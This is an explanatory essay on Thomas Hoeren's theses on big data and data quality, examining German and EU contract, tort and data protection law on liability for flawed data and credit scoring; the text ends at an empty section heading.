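# Thomas Hoeren on big data, data quality and legal responsibility for flawed data

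## What Hoeren means by data quality

Data quality is the degree to which data are fit for a given use. People usually judge it by criteria such as accuracy, completeness and timeliness. It has become more important with big data, the computer analysis of very large and varied collections of data, because companies and public authorities now use such analysis to lend money, price insurance and track epidemics. From 2016 the German lawyer Thomas Hoeren argued that the law had almost no standards for the quality of the data behind these decisions, and that private law, chiefly the law of contract and of compensation for harm, should supply them.

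Hoeren has been professor of information, media and business law at the University of Münster since 1997, and he was a judge on the Düsseldorf court of appeal from 1996 to 2011. He also headed ABIDA ("Assessing Big Data"), a research project funded by the German research ministry. His doctoral thesis was about the supply of software as a sale of goods, so he was interested in how sales law applies to intangible things long before he worked on data.

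Hoeren first published the argument in German in 2016, as a set of theses in the journal *MMR* (from page 8), which he co-edits. The subtitle offered a "first grid" for drawing up legal standards. A second article followed that year in the data protection journal *ZD* (from page 459), on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The account below relies on the English version, Hoeren's *Big data and the legal framework for data quality* (2017), which has ten theses. His chapter *Big Data and Data Quality* (2018) covers the history of the idea and its place in the GDPR. In *Daten im Rechtsverkehr* (2020), Hoeren and Stefan Pinelli, who headed the digital law department at Volkswagen, turned to contracts for industrial data. The 2020 article repeats whole passages on quality from the 2017 text, and Hoeren's essay *Das Informationsrecht ist tot, es lebe das Informationsrecht* (2021)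 repeats some of them again. His position barely changed in five years, even though he predicts in the 2021 essay that much of the debate about AI and big data will be short-lived.

### Correlations and dirty data

Hoeren starts from a change in method: researchers used to begin with a hypothesis about a cause and test it against data. With big data, he writes, analysts can skip the hypothesis, search the data for patterns and draw their knowledge from the correlations they find. He says the consequences for quality criteria are still unknown, and he does not explain why there should be any. The likely reason is that researchers can use a hypothesis to work out which data they need and what those data are supposed to measure. Analysts don't have that check when they search for patterns in data that other people collected for other purposes.

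Hoeren quotes a 2015 article in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a Munich daily, which said that large amounts of dirty data show a trend but no exact result, and that the sheer mass brings the analyst close to the goal. He took this as praise of sloppiness. The argument holds for random errors. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, so a hundred times as many readings make it ten times smaller. But more readings do not reduce a systematic error. If every scale in a country reads two kilograms too heavy, a million weighings give a very precise average that is two kilograms too high.

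Hoeren's example of failure is Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008 to estimate flu levels in the population from search queries. The original model used 45 queries whose frequency had tracked the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness in statistics from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The service promised faster estimates because search data are available at once, while doctors' reports take days or weeks. At the peak of the 2012/13 season, its estimate for the United States was almost double the CDC's figure. Lazer and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, put it at more than double. A follow-up, *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, adds that the service had also overestimated flu the previous season.

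Hoeren had used the case before he wrote his theses. *Big Data*, a 2014 article he wrote with Schermann, Hemsen and other computer scientists and business informatics scholars, cites it as an example of what Lazer and colleagues call "big data hubris". An organisation shows this hubris when it replaces established methods with big data and neglects to ask whether the data are reliable, what context they come from and whether they measure the right thing. By 2017 Hoeren was also asking what remains of the power of a company like Google when its showpiece later turns out to be false.

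Judging by later work, "false" is too strong. In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) measured the service's estimates and the CDC's provisional figures available at the time against the CDC's final figures. Excluding the 2012/13 season, the mean squared error of Flu Trends was about 2.5 times that of the provisional figures. In 2012/13, an outlier, it was more than thirty times as large (5.85 against 0.175). They then corrected the estimates with a statistical model that used the previous three weeks of Google's and the CDC's numbers. This cut the error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012/13, and the corrected estimates were more accurate than the provisional figures. Google had closed the service in 2015 without giving reasons.

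The episode is rather good evidence that big data needs checking against something measured, because the repair depended on the same doctors' reports that the service was supposed to be faster than. It is only weak evidence that big data fails. It is also an odd case of bad data, since nobody has suggested that Google miscounted its searches. Several researchers suspected that heavy press coverage of a severe flu season had led healthy people to search for information about flu. If they were right, the records were correct and up to date but a poor guide to who was ill.

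### Three people who may need protection

According to Hoeren, quality requirements arise in at least three situations. In the first, someone buys raw data and wants the quality that the contract promised. In the second, a customer buys the results of an analysis that someone else has carried out. In the third, the results affect people who have no contract with anyone involved. Hoeren connects the protection of these people with the rules against unfair discrimination.

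One chain of dealings can contain all three. Suppose a telephone company sells payment records to an analytics firm. The firm uses them for scoring, that is, for calculating the probability that a person will behave in a certain way, such as repaying a loan. It sells the scores to a bank, which turns down an applicant. If the telephone company has mixed up two customers with the same name, the analytics firm has bought defective records, the bank has bought a misleading score, and the applicant has lost a loan. The analytics firm can inspect the records it bought, but the bank sees only the score, and the applicant may not learn that a score was used.

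Hoeren did not give the three situations equal attention over time. His 2020 article with Pinelli deals only with machine data traded between businesses, which is a pure case of the first situation. It leaves out personal data and consumer transactions, and with them the applicant at the end of the chain.

### The five levels

The 2018 chapter quotes the privacy scholar Roger Clarke, who holds that data quality is "not an absolute concept" but depends on how the data are used. The 2014 article gives the example of satellite positioning, whose precision varies with the number of satellites in range. The same position reading, twenty metres out, is accurate enough for estimating traffic on a motorway but not for telling which of two neighbouring shops a person entered.

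Hoeren structures the concept of data quality with a five-level model borrowed from the Chinese researchers Li Cai and Yangyong Zhu, who published it in 2015. Most of the levels have their own criteria.

| Level | Criteria | What the data must satisfy, in Hoeren's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Accessibility, timeliness | Users can reach the data through an interface and obtain them free or at a reasonable price; the data arrive on time and receive regular updates |
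| Usability | Credibility | The data come from a specialised organisation, experts check them regularly, and the values lie in a known or acceptable range |
| Reliability | Accuracy, consistency, integrity, completeness | The values reflect the true state of the source, still match after processing, agree with other sources, have a sound structure and lack nothing that the use requires |
| Relevance | Fitness | The data bear on the user's theme, even if they cover only one aspect of it |
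| Presentation quality | Readability | Content, format and coding are clear and understandable |

The word "level" is slightly misleading, since the model doesn't require data to pass one level before reaching the next. A list of company addresses that a chamber of commerce compiled with great care in 2012 may be credible, complete and easy to read, but a firm that uses it for a mailing in 2017 will still get many letters back because the list is no longer timely. A historian of the local economy could use the same list without trouble. Google's search records, by contrast, were very timely but of doubtful relevance.

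Hoeren concludes from the five-level model that the whole procedure needs an appropriate structure, from data entry to the presentation of the correlations, and that checking the input is not enough. He warns that an analyst who enters data incorrectly, inconsistently or twice can reach factually wrong results by mathematically correct and apparently clean methods. The model has no separate criterion for duplicates, so a user would have to treat them under integrity or consistency. An older list of criteria from the 1990s, which Hoeren also cites, includes uniqueness, meaning that each thing appears only once.

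A bigger difficulty for a lawyer is that the model lists the respects in which data can be good or bad but gives no thresholds, such as how many missing entries make a data set incomplete or how old an address may be. In 2014 Schermann and colleagues had asked when data count as flawed at all. They looked at a similar list in American guidelines for federal agencies and concluded that general criteria were not in sight and that the answer would depend on the individual case. Hoeren is more hopeful about standards in his later texts, but the model he adopts does not remove the reason for the earlier doubt.

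### Neither right nor wrong

One of the ten theses is that sorting data into "right" and "wrong" makes no sense. Hoeren argues that big data works with correlations and probabilities, which are not suited to being judged true or false. He adds that treating a probability as a fact is one of the biggest sources of liability in the field. He cites the American sociologist danah boyd, who warned in 2010 that "bigger data are not always better data" and that people who do not understand the limits of their data, or their own biases, will misinterpret the data.

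For the results of an analysis the thesis is sound, at least as long as only one person is in question. If a score gives an applicant a 20% chance of default and she repays every instalment, the score was not wrong. Nor would a default have proved it right. Over many cases, though, a probability can be tested. Of a thousand applicants with that score, about two hundred should default, and if five hundred do, the scoring is bad in a perfectly ordinary sense. That is also how Kandula and Shaman could measure Flu Trends, as a distance from the final figures and not as a yes or no. (It sits a little awkwardly with Hoeren's own description of the service as false.)

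The thesis goes too far when applied to input data. A record that the applicant missed a payment in March is either right or wrong. Hoeren's own model relies on this kind of truth, because its accuracy criterion requires values to reflect the true state of the source. He comes closer to a workable position in the 2018 chapter, where he distinguishes accuracy in the engineer's sense, which is a matter of degree, from the correctness of a statement about a person, which is not. A legal rule could apply the first to measurements and estimates and the second to records of events.

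Hoeren's remark about liability would apply if, for example, an analytics firm reported a 20% risk of default and a form at the bank turned this into "bad debtor". Even if the calculation was flawless, replacing the probability with that label would cause damage. Hoeren cites no court case here, and the German text of 2020 refers to a liability trap, so he is best read as predicting where disputes will arise. Whether the injured party could recover anything depends on gaps in contract and tort law.

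### Had the work on standards stalled?

Hoeren blames computer science for part of the law's difficulty. In his 2017 article, he says the technical discussion of data quality flourished from the 1990s until 2008 and led to the founding of a German data quality society, the DGDQ. The discussion then subsided, and the society in effect disbanded. He describes an international standard, ISO 8000, as only "under consideration", in a form nobody could yet foresee. Three years later, Hoeren and Pinelli wrote that people were still considering it.

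This is wrong on the dates. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) includes the year of publication in the name of each standard. ISO/IEC 25012:2008 is a general model of data quality with fifteen characteristics, among them accuracy, completeness, consistency, credibility and currentness. ISO 8000 is a series, and one of its early parts, ISO 8000-110:2009, covers the exchange of master data, the basic records that companies keep on products, suppliers and the like. ISO 8000-8:2015 deals with concepts and measurement. Parts of ISO 8000 had been in print for more than seven years when the English article appeared, and for more than ten when Hoeren and Pinelli repeated the point. The footnote to the claim cites a 2010 study entitled "Research on ISO 8000 Series Standards for Data Quality".

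Hoeren's other sources don't suggest that the discussion had died either. He cites the second edition of a German handbook on data quality, published in 2011, and the five-level model dates from 2015. *Datability*, a 2014 journal editorial by Hildebrand and Knoll, introduces an article by the president of the DGIQ, a German society for information and data quality, who wanted to use big data as an opportunity to improve data quality. Hoeren gives different initials, so he may have meant another society, but the DGIQ had not disbanded.

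A narrower version of Hoeren's complaint still holds. ISO/IEC 25012 lists data quality characteristics but leaves users to set the required values, and the early parts of ISO 8000 concern orderly company records more than the mixed and probabilistic material of big data. ISO/IEC 5259-1:2024, a standard made for analytics and machine learning, was published after all of Hoeren's texts on the subject. In 2018 he put the point more carefully, writing that there were no globally valid and recognised industry standards for data quality. Recognition matters more than publication to a court that has to decide what a buyer of data was entitled to expect. Hoeren mentions aviation as an exception, since a 2010 EU regulation has an annex of quality requirements for aeronautical data.

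## Who is liable for flawed data under contract and tort law

A buyer who receives flawed data can rely on warranty, which makes a seller liable for delivering something that lacks the agreed or expected quality. Anyone without a contract has to turn to tort law, which gives compensation for wrongful harm. The German Civil Code (BGB) contains the general rules on both. Hoeren calls the warranty rules outdated in the second of his ten theses and the tort rules worthless in the third, but the second thesis is much harder to defend than the third.

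### What a buyer of data may expect

Hoeren takes his evidence on contracts from disputes about books, which he thinks were once the only form in which anyone could sell information. The courts found it hard to determine what use the parties intended for a book, so they did not protect a reader's hopes about its content. A buyer could complain about missing pages, an unusually large number of misprints or a statute book that was completely out of date. For anything else, the buyer needed a guarantee or a separate contract for advice.

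One reason for this caution was that warranty does not depend on fault, so a publisher would otherwise have to answer for every wrong statement in a book, however carefully it had worked. Another was that the German constitution protects the freedom of authors and publishers. In 1970 the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest court for civil cases, reasoned that normal production methods prevent most misprints but not all, so readers cannot always expect a text to be free of them.

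Hoeren sees no reason to give data sellers the same privilege. He points to a reform that took effect in 2002 and extended the rules on the sale of goods to "other objects" (§ 453(1) BGB). The government's explanation of the bill listed electricity, district heating, know-how and software as examples. Hoeren and Pinelli put data in the same group, citing two lower-court decisions. A business that buys defective data can therefore demand a corrected delivery, reduce the price or withdraw from the contract. It can also claim damages unless the seller shows that it was not at fault.

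This result weakens the thesis that the warranty rules are obsolete, because the statute does cover data. The outdated part is the case law on books, whose reasons hardly apply to a file of payment records. The lack of recognised standards does hurt the buyer if the contract doesn't specify quality, because § 434 BGB then requires the quality that is usual for things of the same kind and that a buyer may expect.

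Some remedies also work poorly for data. A seller can easily send a corrected file, but a buyer who withdraws from the contract has to return what it received, and it may have copied the data many times. Hoeren and Pinelli say that the buyer has to delete the data instead, and that only destroying the storage medium makes deletion certain. The buyer may also keep what it learned from the data and any products it built with the data.

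### Shifting the risk back to the buyer

In their 2020 article, Hoeren and Pinelli still call the warranty rules outdated, but they conclude that "the good old BGB" can handle data contracts. They also explain how a seller can avoid most of the liability that the BGB creates.

Their argument concerns standard terms, the clauses that one party drafts for many contracts. Under § 309 BGB, a seller cannot use such terms to exclude warranty for newly made things but generally can for used ones. Hoeren and Pinelli note that data do not wear out. The EU Court of Justice made a similar point about e-books in *Tom Kabinet* (2019), calling used digital copies perfect substitutes for new ones. Hoeren and Pinelli conclude that the distinction between new and used makes no sense for data, and that the strict rule therefore does not apply, leaving only the general fairness test of § 307 BGB. They argue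 that this test allows a seller to shift most of the risk of defects to the buyer, but not to exclude all liability.

The conclusion doesn't follow easily, because one could at least as naturally treat data that never wear out as always new and apply the strict rule. Hoeren and Pinelli mention this possibility and then drop it. The argument is also unnecessary for the contracts they discuss, since § 310(1) BGB already exempts terms between businesses from § 309, although courts may take § 309's prohibitions into account when they apply the fairness test.

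In 2017, Hoeren called for a legal regime that guarantees high data quality in the interest of buyers. One could reconcile that call with Hoeren and Pinelli's advice to sellers if the law sets a high standard by default and lets two companies agree on a lower one for a lower price. That position is defensible for two car manufacturers exchanging machine data. But standard terms are usually not negotiated, and a seller who can shift most of the risk has little reason to improve its data. Hoeren and Pinelli still call it a "vision" to enforce quality standards with tough instruments of civil law, but they do not explain how much of that vision would remain if sellers followed their advice.

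For data contracts concluded after 12 September 2025, the EU Data Act bars a business from imposing terms on another business that exclude liability for gross negligence, remove all remedies for non-performance or let the seller alone decide whether the data match the contract. Separate rules on digital products have protected consumers since 2022 and include a right to updates.

### Financial loss without injury

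Under § 823(1) BGB, anyone who intentionally or negligently injures another person's life, body, health, freedom, property or "other right" must compensate that person. The provision does not cover pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not result from one of these injuries. Hoeren cites a 1995 decision of the Karlsruhe court of appeal for the view that deleting data can count as damage to property, because the owner can no longer use the storage medium as he wishes. A company that carelessly circulates false information about someone may therefore not be liable, even though a technician who carelessly wiped that person's disk would be.

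This rule reflects judges' understandable fear of liability to an indeterminate class for an indeterminate amount, which American decisions quoted by Hoeren warn about. One wrong entry in a widely used source can cost thousands of people money. The fear is more justified for a newspaper, whose readers are unknown, than for a credit agency, which keeps a file on each named company and knows which bank has asked about it.

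German law makes an exception for damage to a person's credit. Under § 824 BGB, someone who asserts or spreads an untrue fact that is likely to endanger another's credit must pay for the resulting loss if he should have known that it was untrue. According to lecture notes from Universität Greifswald, the provision protects a business reputation only as far as it is deserved, so it does not cover true statements or opinions. Its second paragraph exempts a sender who did not know that the statement was untrue, if he or the recipient had a legitimate interest in the communication. A credit agency will invoke this exemption, since a lender has an obvious interest in the report. The dispute is then about how thoroughly the agency had to check the report before sending it.

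### Is a credit rating a fact?

The BGH classed credit ratings as opinions in its judgment of 22 February 2011 (VI ZR 120/10). A businessman had sued a credit agency from the Creditreform association to stop it from storing an unfavourable rating. He lost because the agency had described the facts correctly and the rating was its own evaluation of them (Becker, 2011, *Zur Haftung für kreditbeeinträchtigende Bonitätsauskünfte*). The court held that freedom of opinion also applies in business, and it gave weight to the interests of the companies that ask for such information. Credit agencies can thus rely in tort law on the free-speech privilege that Hoeren denies to data sellers in contract law.

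Hoeren concludes from this judgment that § 824 protects a company against a score that makes it lose a loan, but not against the wrong factual basis of that score. This reverses the rule he has just reported, under which § 824 covers false facts and not opinions. The case before the BGH also didn't involve any false facts. Becker considers a rating unlawful if it rests on false facts or departs wildly from what others would conclude from the same facts.

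Hoeren's next argument has the same weakness. German courts treat the right to carry on an established business as one of the "other rights" in § 823(1) and weigh it against the other side's interests. Hoeren thinks this right is no help, because the constitution allows people to spread "true and objective information" on the market. But a rating based on another company's unpaid bills is not true information, so the passage he quotes would not protect it.

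His worry still has some basis. If an agency sends the bank only a grade, the false record stays with the agency, which can then argue that it has asserted no fact. The BGH allowed for an exception where the recipient sees mainly the underlying facts and the element of opinion is secondary. LfDI Baden-Württemberg (2021), the state's data protection authority, reports that banks treat a grade such as "moderately creditworthy" as unquestionable fact and usually refuse the loan. If so, the exception should apply quite often. But a court could reply that a bank may follow a grade without question and still know that it is an opinion.

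The Frankfurt court of appeal had already examined the data behind a credit score in April 2015, in a judgment (24 U 82/14) that Hoeren does not discuss. According to *Scoring*, by exali, a company that sells liability insurance to credit agencies, a merchant with a clean payment record had received the worst possible risk grade. The agency had marked him down for his line of business and legal form, and had also counted missing information against him. It pleaded freedom of opinion, but the court found the data unsuitable as a basis for the score. The merchant had sued over unlawful interference with his business, so he did not need to show that anyone had stated a false fact.

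It is uncertain how far the BGH would follow. In a press case of 10 March 2026, the BGH (2026) held that the constitution also protects "false" or unfounded opinions, even when a newspaper presents them as the result of research that did not sufficiently support them. A credit agency could rely on that ruling, but it would have to explain why a grade it calculates and sells to a lender for a particular decision deserves the same freedom as criticism in the press.

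### An illustration: 2,000 wrong records

Suppose a company sells a scoring firm 100,000 records of business payments, 2,000 of which are attached to the wrong company. A bank relies on one of the resulting scores and turns down a financially sound company whose file contains another company's unpaid invoices. Only 2% of the records are wrong, but up to 4,000 companies may have a flawed file, because each misplaced record is missing from one company's file and wrongly appears in another's.

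| Claim | Legal basis | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring firm against data seller | Warranty (§§ 434, 453 BGB) | No agreed error rate; late complaint; standard terms that limit liability |
| Bank against scoring firm | Contract for the score | The bank may never discover the error, and it must prove lost profit |
| Company against data seller | False statement of fact (§ 824 BGB) | No negligence, or a legitimate interest in the statement |
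| Company against scoring firm | § 824 BGB if the report repeats the false record; otherwise the right to an established business | A bare score is an opinion; the firm may have had no reason to doubt the records |
| Company against bank | Normally none | The bank is free to refuse a loan |

The scoring firm is in the best position, especially if its contract limits the error rate. A limit of 0.5% would allow 500 wrong records, and the file contains 2,000. Without a limit, the seller will say that 2% is normal in the trade, and the firm will find that hard to refute. The firm also has to act quickly, because the German Commercial Code requires business buyers to inspect goods promptly and report defects, and a court would probably apply this duty to data. Comparing 200 randomly chosen records with the original invoices would be enough here. The firm should find about four errors, and the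 chance of finding none is below 2%. But it needs access to the invoices or an equally reliable source.

The amount of the loss is also hard to prove. For this reason, Fries and Scheufen, two writers on machine data whom Hoeren and Pinelli cite, consider the statutory law of damages unsuitable for much of the data trade and recommend contractual penalties, which fix a sum in advance. The bank can have the score recalculated with the correct records. If the estimated risk of default falls from 20% to 2%, the bank has good evidence that the error mattered, but it still has to show what it would have earned from the loan.

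The rejected company has more options than Hoeren's third thesis suggests. Its best claim may be against the data seller, with which it has never dealt. The seller told the scoring firm that the company had left invoices unpaid, which is clearly a false statement of fact, while the scoring firm passed on only a number. Becker notes that if the company can prove liability, a court may estimate the profit it would have made in the ordinary course of events. If the false report drives the company into insolvency, he would set the minimum damages at the sum needed to pay all its creditors, or at less if it would have failed later anyway.

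None of this helps a company that does not know why it was refused. The Frankfurt merchant found out about his grade only because a supplier told him.

The Kiel regional court decided a very similar dispute on 29 February 2024 (6 O 151/23). An online portal that automatically gathers company information from public registers had attached a notice to the wrong company, which then appeared to face removal from the register for lack of assets. The operator pointed out that software had made the mistake without human involvement, but the court held it responsible because it had chosen to use the software and publish the results. The court ordered it not to repeat the statement. The ruling is good evidence against the view that tort law is worthless for flawed data, but weaker evidence on compensation, because a claimant must prove fault to get damages but not to get an order of this kind. The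 portal had also published the false fact itself, whereas a scoring firm may publish only a grade.

### Books, charts and software

Hoeren uses the Ninth Circuit's *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) to show that the problem is not unique to Germany. Two mushroom enthusiasts became critically ill and needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which mushrooms were safe to eat. They sued Putnam, which had bought finished copies from a British publisher and distributed them in the United States without writing or editing the book.

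The Ninth Circuit, a federal court of appeals, refused to apply product liability, under which a manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it has taken all possible care. The court reasoned that product liability was made for tangible things such as tyres and insecticides, and that applying it to ideas could deter people from sharing them. The negligence claim also failed. Hoeren reports that the court recognised a basic duty of publishers to investigate the contents of their books, but the court held that publishers have no such duty unless they take one on, for instance by guaranteeing the content.

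Hoeren also leaves out the part of the opinion that matters most for data. The injured readers had compared the encyclopedia with aeronautical charts, which several American courts had treated as products. The judges accepted that charts are products because they are highly technical tools, like a compass. They added that software that fails to produce its intended result might also be a product. They considered the encyclopedia more like a book on how to use a compass. By that reasoning, a data file that a machine reads and acts on looks more like a chart than a book, so the case leaves more room for liability for data than Hoeren suggests. This reasoning would still not help the company that lost its loan. In *Sinai v. Books* (1993), where the claimant had suffered only economic loss, the Ninth Circuit held that California law allows no strict liability for such loss, and it followed *Winter*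 on negligence.

The EU Court of Justice has since drawn a similar distinction in *KRONE-Verlag* (C-65/20), decided in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service and not one of the printed paper's inherent characteristics. It left open liability on other grounds, such as fault.

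The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, expressly makes software a product, but its recitals state that information is not a product and exclude the content of digital files such as e-books. The directive still covers some data, because it includes digital services that a product needs to work. The recitals give the example of a continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. Member states must transpose the directive by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. In December 2025, the German government approved a bill to transpose it.

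For someone injured by a machine because of bad data, the directive improves on the law Hoeren described. It does not help the rejected company, because only natural persons can claim under it and it does not cover pure economic loss.

The directive also bears on training data, the data from which a machine-learning system learns. Herbert Zech wrote about liability for such data in 2022 (*NJW* 2022, 502). Under the directive, the manufacturer of an AI system is liable if a defect in the code or the training data injures someone. It is less clear whether a firm that only supplied the data is liable. The directive also makes manufacturers of defective components liable, and components can be intangible, but it would be odd to treat data as a component if information is not a product. A manufacturer that has paid compensation may therefore have to rely on its contract with the supplier, including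 any limits it places on the supplier's liability.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal and did so later that year. Even under the directive, national law would have determined which losses deserve compensation, so the rejected company would still have had to rely on § 824 or the right to an established business.

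## Whether data protection law should police accuracy

Someone who thinks she was denied a loan because of a wrong record can start with the GDPR rather than the Civil Code. She can ask the credit agency what data it holds on her and have mistakes corrected, and a public authority can fine the agency. Hoeren's sixth thesis is that legislators put such rules in the wrong place. He thinks data quality is a matter for civil law in general and has little to do with data protection.

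### How a rule of fairness became punishable

Hoeren traces the accuracy rule to the US Privacy Act of 1974, which obliges federal agencies, but not companies, to keep personal records as accurate, relevant, timely and complete as fairness requires. He quotes with approval an official US commission that in 1977 preferred to rely on the market to correct rejections based on faulty information. He omits a counterexample, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which obliges private credit agencies to follow reasonable procedures to assure the "maximum possible accuracy" of their reports and lets consumers sue them for damages.

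The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, included accuracy in its non-binding privacy guidelines of 1980. Some members of its expert group had doubts, as Hoeren later did, about whether data quality was part of privacy. Article 6 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive then required personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date".

Hoeren goes too far when he says that the Directive's principles remained mere recommendations because they carried no sanctions, and that Germany never transposed the accuracy rule. A directive binds the member states, and this one required them to provide for sanctions and compensation. In *Österreichischer Rundfunk* (2003), a judgment Hoeren cites, the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) held that individuals could rely directly on another part of the same article. The old Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG) also obliged companies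 to correct inaccurate data, although it had no general duty to keep data accurate.

The GDPR repeats the rule, known as the accuracy principle, in Article 5(1)(d). It adds that the controller (whoever decides why and how to process the data) must take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay. A company that breaches the rule faces a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Hoeren calls this change disastrous. He writes that it emerged from closed negotiations between the Commission, the Parliament and the Council, and that nobody can identify who wanted it. The Parliament is a good candidate, since its position of March 2014 would have allowed fines of up to 5% of turnover for a breach of any obligation in the regulation.

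### Scoring rules from § 28b to § 37a

Germany had one detailed rule on data quality, § 28b BDSG, which came from a 2009 reform. A company could use a score to decide about a contract with a person only if the data behind the score were demonstrably relevant to the predicted behaviour under a scientifically recognised mathematical-statistical method.

Hoeren concluded from this wording that the rule could also cover a health insurer's predictions about its customers, because the section did not mention credit and the government had defined scoring as calculating the probability of a certain behaviour. He also concluded that the word "demonstrably" put the burden of explanation and proof on the analyst, and that the supervisory authority could demand that proof. Both conclusions are plausible, but the section dealt with the relevance of data, not their truth. Unpaid invoices may well predict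 default, but § 28b did not address whether a particular invoice was really unpaid.

Hoeren regretted that the drafts of the GDPR did not adopt this test. The final text does so in part, because recital 71, a non-binding guide to interpretation, calls for "appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures" and for measures against errors. Germany kept the test in § 31 of its new BDSG, which took effect with the GDPR in May 2018.

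A dispute over SCHUFA, the largest German credit agency, then put § 31 in doubt. Article 22 GDPR generally prohibits fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and the banks made the decisions. As the law firm Heuking (2026) explains, the CJEU ruled in December 2023 (C-634/21) that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the score is decisive for what a third party does, such as granting a loan. Such scoring therefore needs an exception to this ban, and the CJEU left the German court to decide whether § 31 was a valid one.

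The CJEU's February 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) is more useful to someone who suspects an error. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula was not enough. If a credit agency invokes trade secrets, it must submit the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see. Data protection law can thus supply the evidence for the civil claims that Hoeren prefers.

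A bill that the Bundestag received in 2024 would have replaced § 31, but it lapsed at the end of the parliamentary term. The Bundestag passed a new version on 17 April 2026, according to a motion in the Bavarian parliament, *§ 37a Bundesdatenschutzgesetz*, which already calls for an early evaluation. The act appeared in the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026) on 18 May. The committee report on the act, the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), sets 20 November 2026 as the date of entry into force for the new § 37a BDSG and contains the section's main conditions:

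| Subject | Rule in § 37a BDSG |
|---|---|
| Method | The data must still be demonstrably relevant under a scientifically recognised method |
| Prohibited data | Sensitive data such as health or religion; age, sex and name; data from social networks; payments into and out of bank accounts; addresses |
| Unpaid debts | Credit agencies may count them only in listed cases, for example after a final judgment, or after two written reminders and a warning if the debtor has not disputed the debt |
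| Explanation | On request, the person learns which data and criteria went into the score, how much the most influential ones weighed, how meaningful the score is and who received it |
| Challenge | The person may contest a decision that rests on the score and have a human decide |

The rule on debts goes beyond § 28b because it deals with the reliability of the record itself. The right to an explanation is also a real change. Blasek (2025) reports that people had received their scores and a rough account of the method, such as "logistic regression", but had not been told which items counted and how much.

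Industry objected to the list of prohibited data. The credit agency CRIF, in *Änderungen des §37a BDSG für mehr Rechtssicherheit* (2024), considered parts of the earlier draft contrary to EU law. Bitkom (2026), an association of digital companies, argued that a ban without exceptions on address and account data endangers established fraud prevention methods. Account transactions are probably among the best evidence of whether someone can pay, so a score that ignores them may predict less well. The legislature accepted that risk to limit discrimination and other harm to the people concerned. Hoeren could fairly reply that pursuing these aims will sometimes mean deliberately lowering data quality.

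### Companies, a rich uncle and missing mathematicians

One of Hoeren's three main arguments for moving accuracy out of data protection law is that wrong data also harm companies, which the GDPR does not protect. This is correct, and § 37a likewise covers only natural persons. A limited company whose file contains another firm's debts has no right to rectification under the GDPR.

Hoeren cites the *Kirch* case to show the fatal consequences of incorrect statements about a company's solvency, but the example is badly chosen. In February 2002 Rolf Breuer, then head of Deutsche Bank, suggested in a television interview that banks would not lend more money to Leo Kirch's media group, which collapsed soon afterwards. The Federal Court of Justice did not find in 2006 that Breuer had said anything false. It held that a bank must not endanger its borrower's credit even with true statements, because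 the loan contract requires loyalty. The case is therefore about confidentiality, which is rather close to data protection. Companies do still lack the protection that individuals have, but that is a reason to give companies a similar right, not to take the existing one away from individuals.

Hoeren also imagines a borrower who receives a very good credit score because the agency used outdated data or his rich uncle's data. Hoeren says this borrower has no reason to complain, although he would insist on accuracy if the mistake had hurt him. But the borrower may have a reason, since he could end up with a loan he cannot repay. The act that introduced § 37a also allows ordinary consumer loans only if repayment is likely, and requires lenders to check this with relevant and accurate information. Even if the borrower only profits from the error, his case is weak evidence against a right to accurate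 data, because people often have rights they would rather not use on a particular occasion.

A better version of the argument is that companies want good data anyway, for their own decisions. That is true on average, but a lender that knows 2% of its records are wrong may find it cheaper to lose a few good customers than to check every file, and those customers are turned away because of its errors. An individual right to rectification is useful because it applies even when the correction is unprofitable for the lender.

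Hoeren's thesis fails as a description of current EU law because of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which he does not discuss. Article 8 of the Charter protects personal data, and Article 8(2) gives everyone the right to have data about them rectified. A narrower thesis remains, because the Charter guarantees the correction of a record but may not guarantee a statistically sound scoring model.

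Hoeren argues that supervisory authorities have never had the task of judging such a model, lack the expertise for it, and would have to hire mathematicians. The government had ruled out the extra cost when it drafted § 28b. He also fears that the broad definition of personal data would turn the authorities into a "super-authority". However, a legislature cannot leave the matter to the civil courts alone, because Article 8(3) of the Charter gives oversight to independent authorities, as the European Law Blog (2024) points out. Some authorities have since acquired more technical staff. The French authority, CNIL, set up a five-person AI department in 2023, and the European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities cooperate, can call on a pool of outside experts. These resources do not prove that an authority can audit a credit score, but civil courts have no mathematicians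 either and appoint experts when they need them.

There are also few models to check. The Bundestag committee expected § 37a to affect about a dozen companies. It estimated that people would contest about 20,000 assessments a year and that a company would spend fifteen minutes on each. That may be enough time to notice another person's invoice in the file, but not to test a statistical model. An authority should check each model once for everyone, because individual complaints are a poor substitute for such a check.

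### "Accurate" and "correct"

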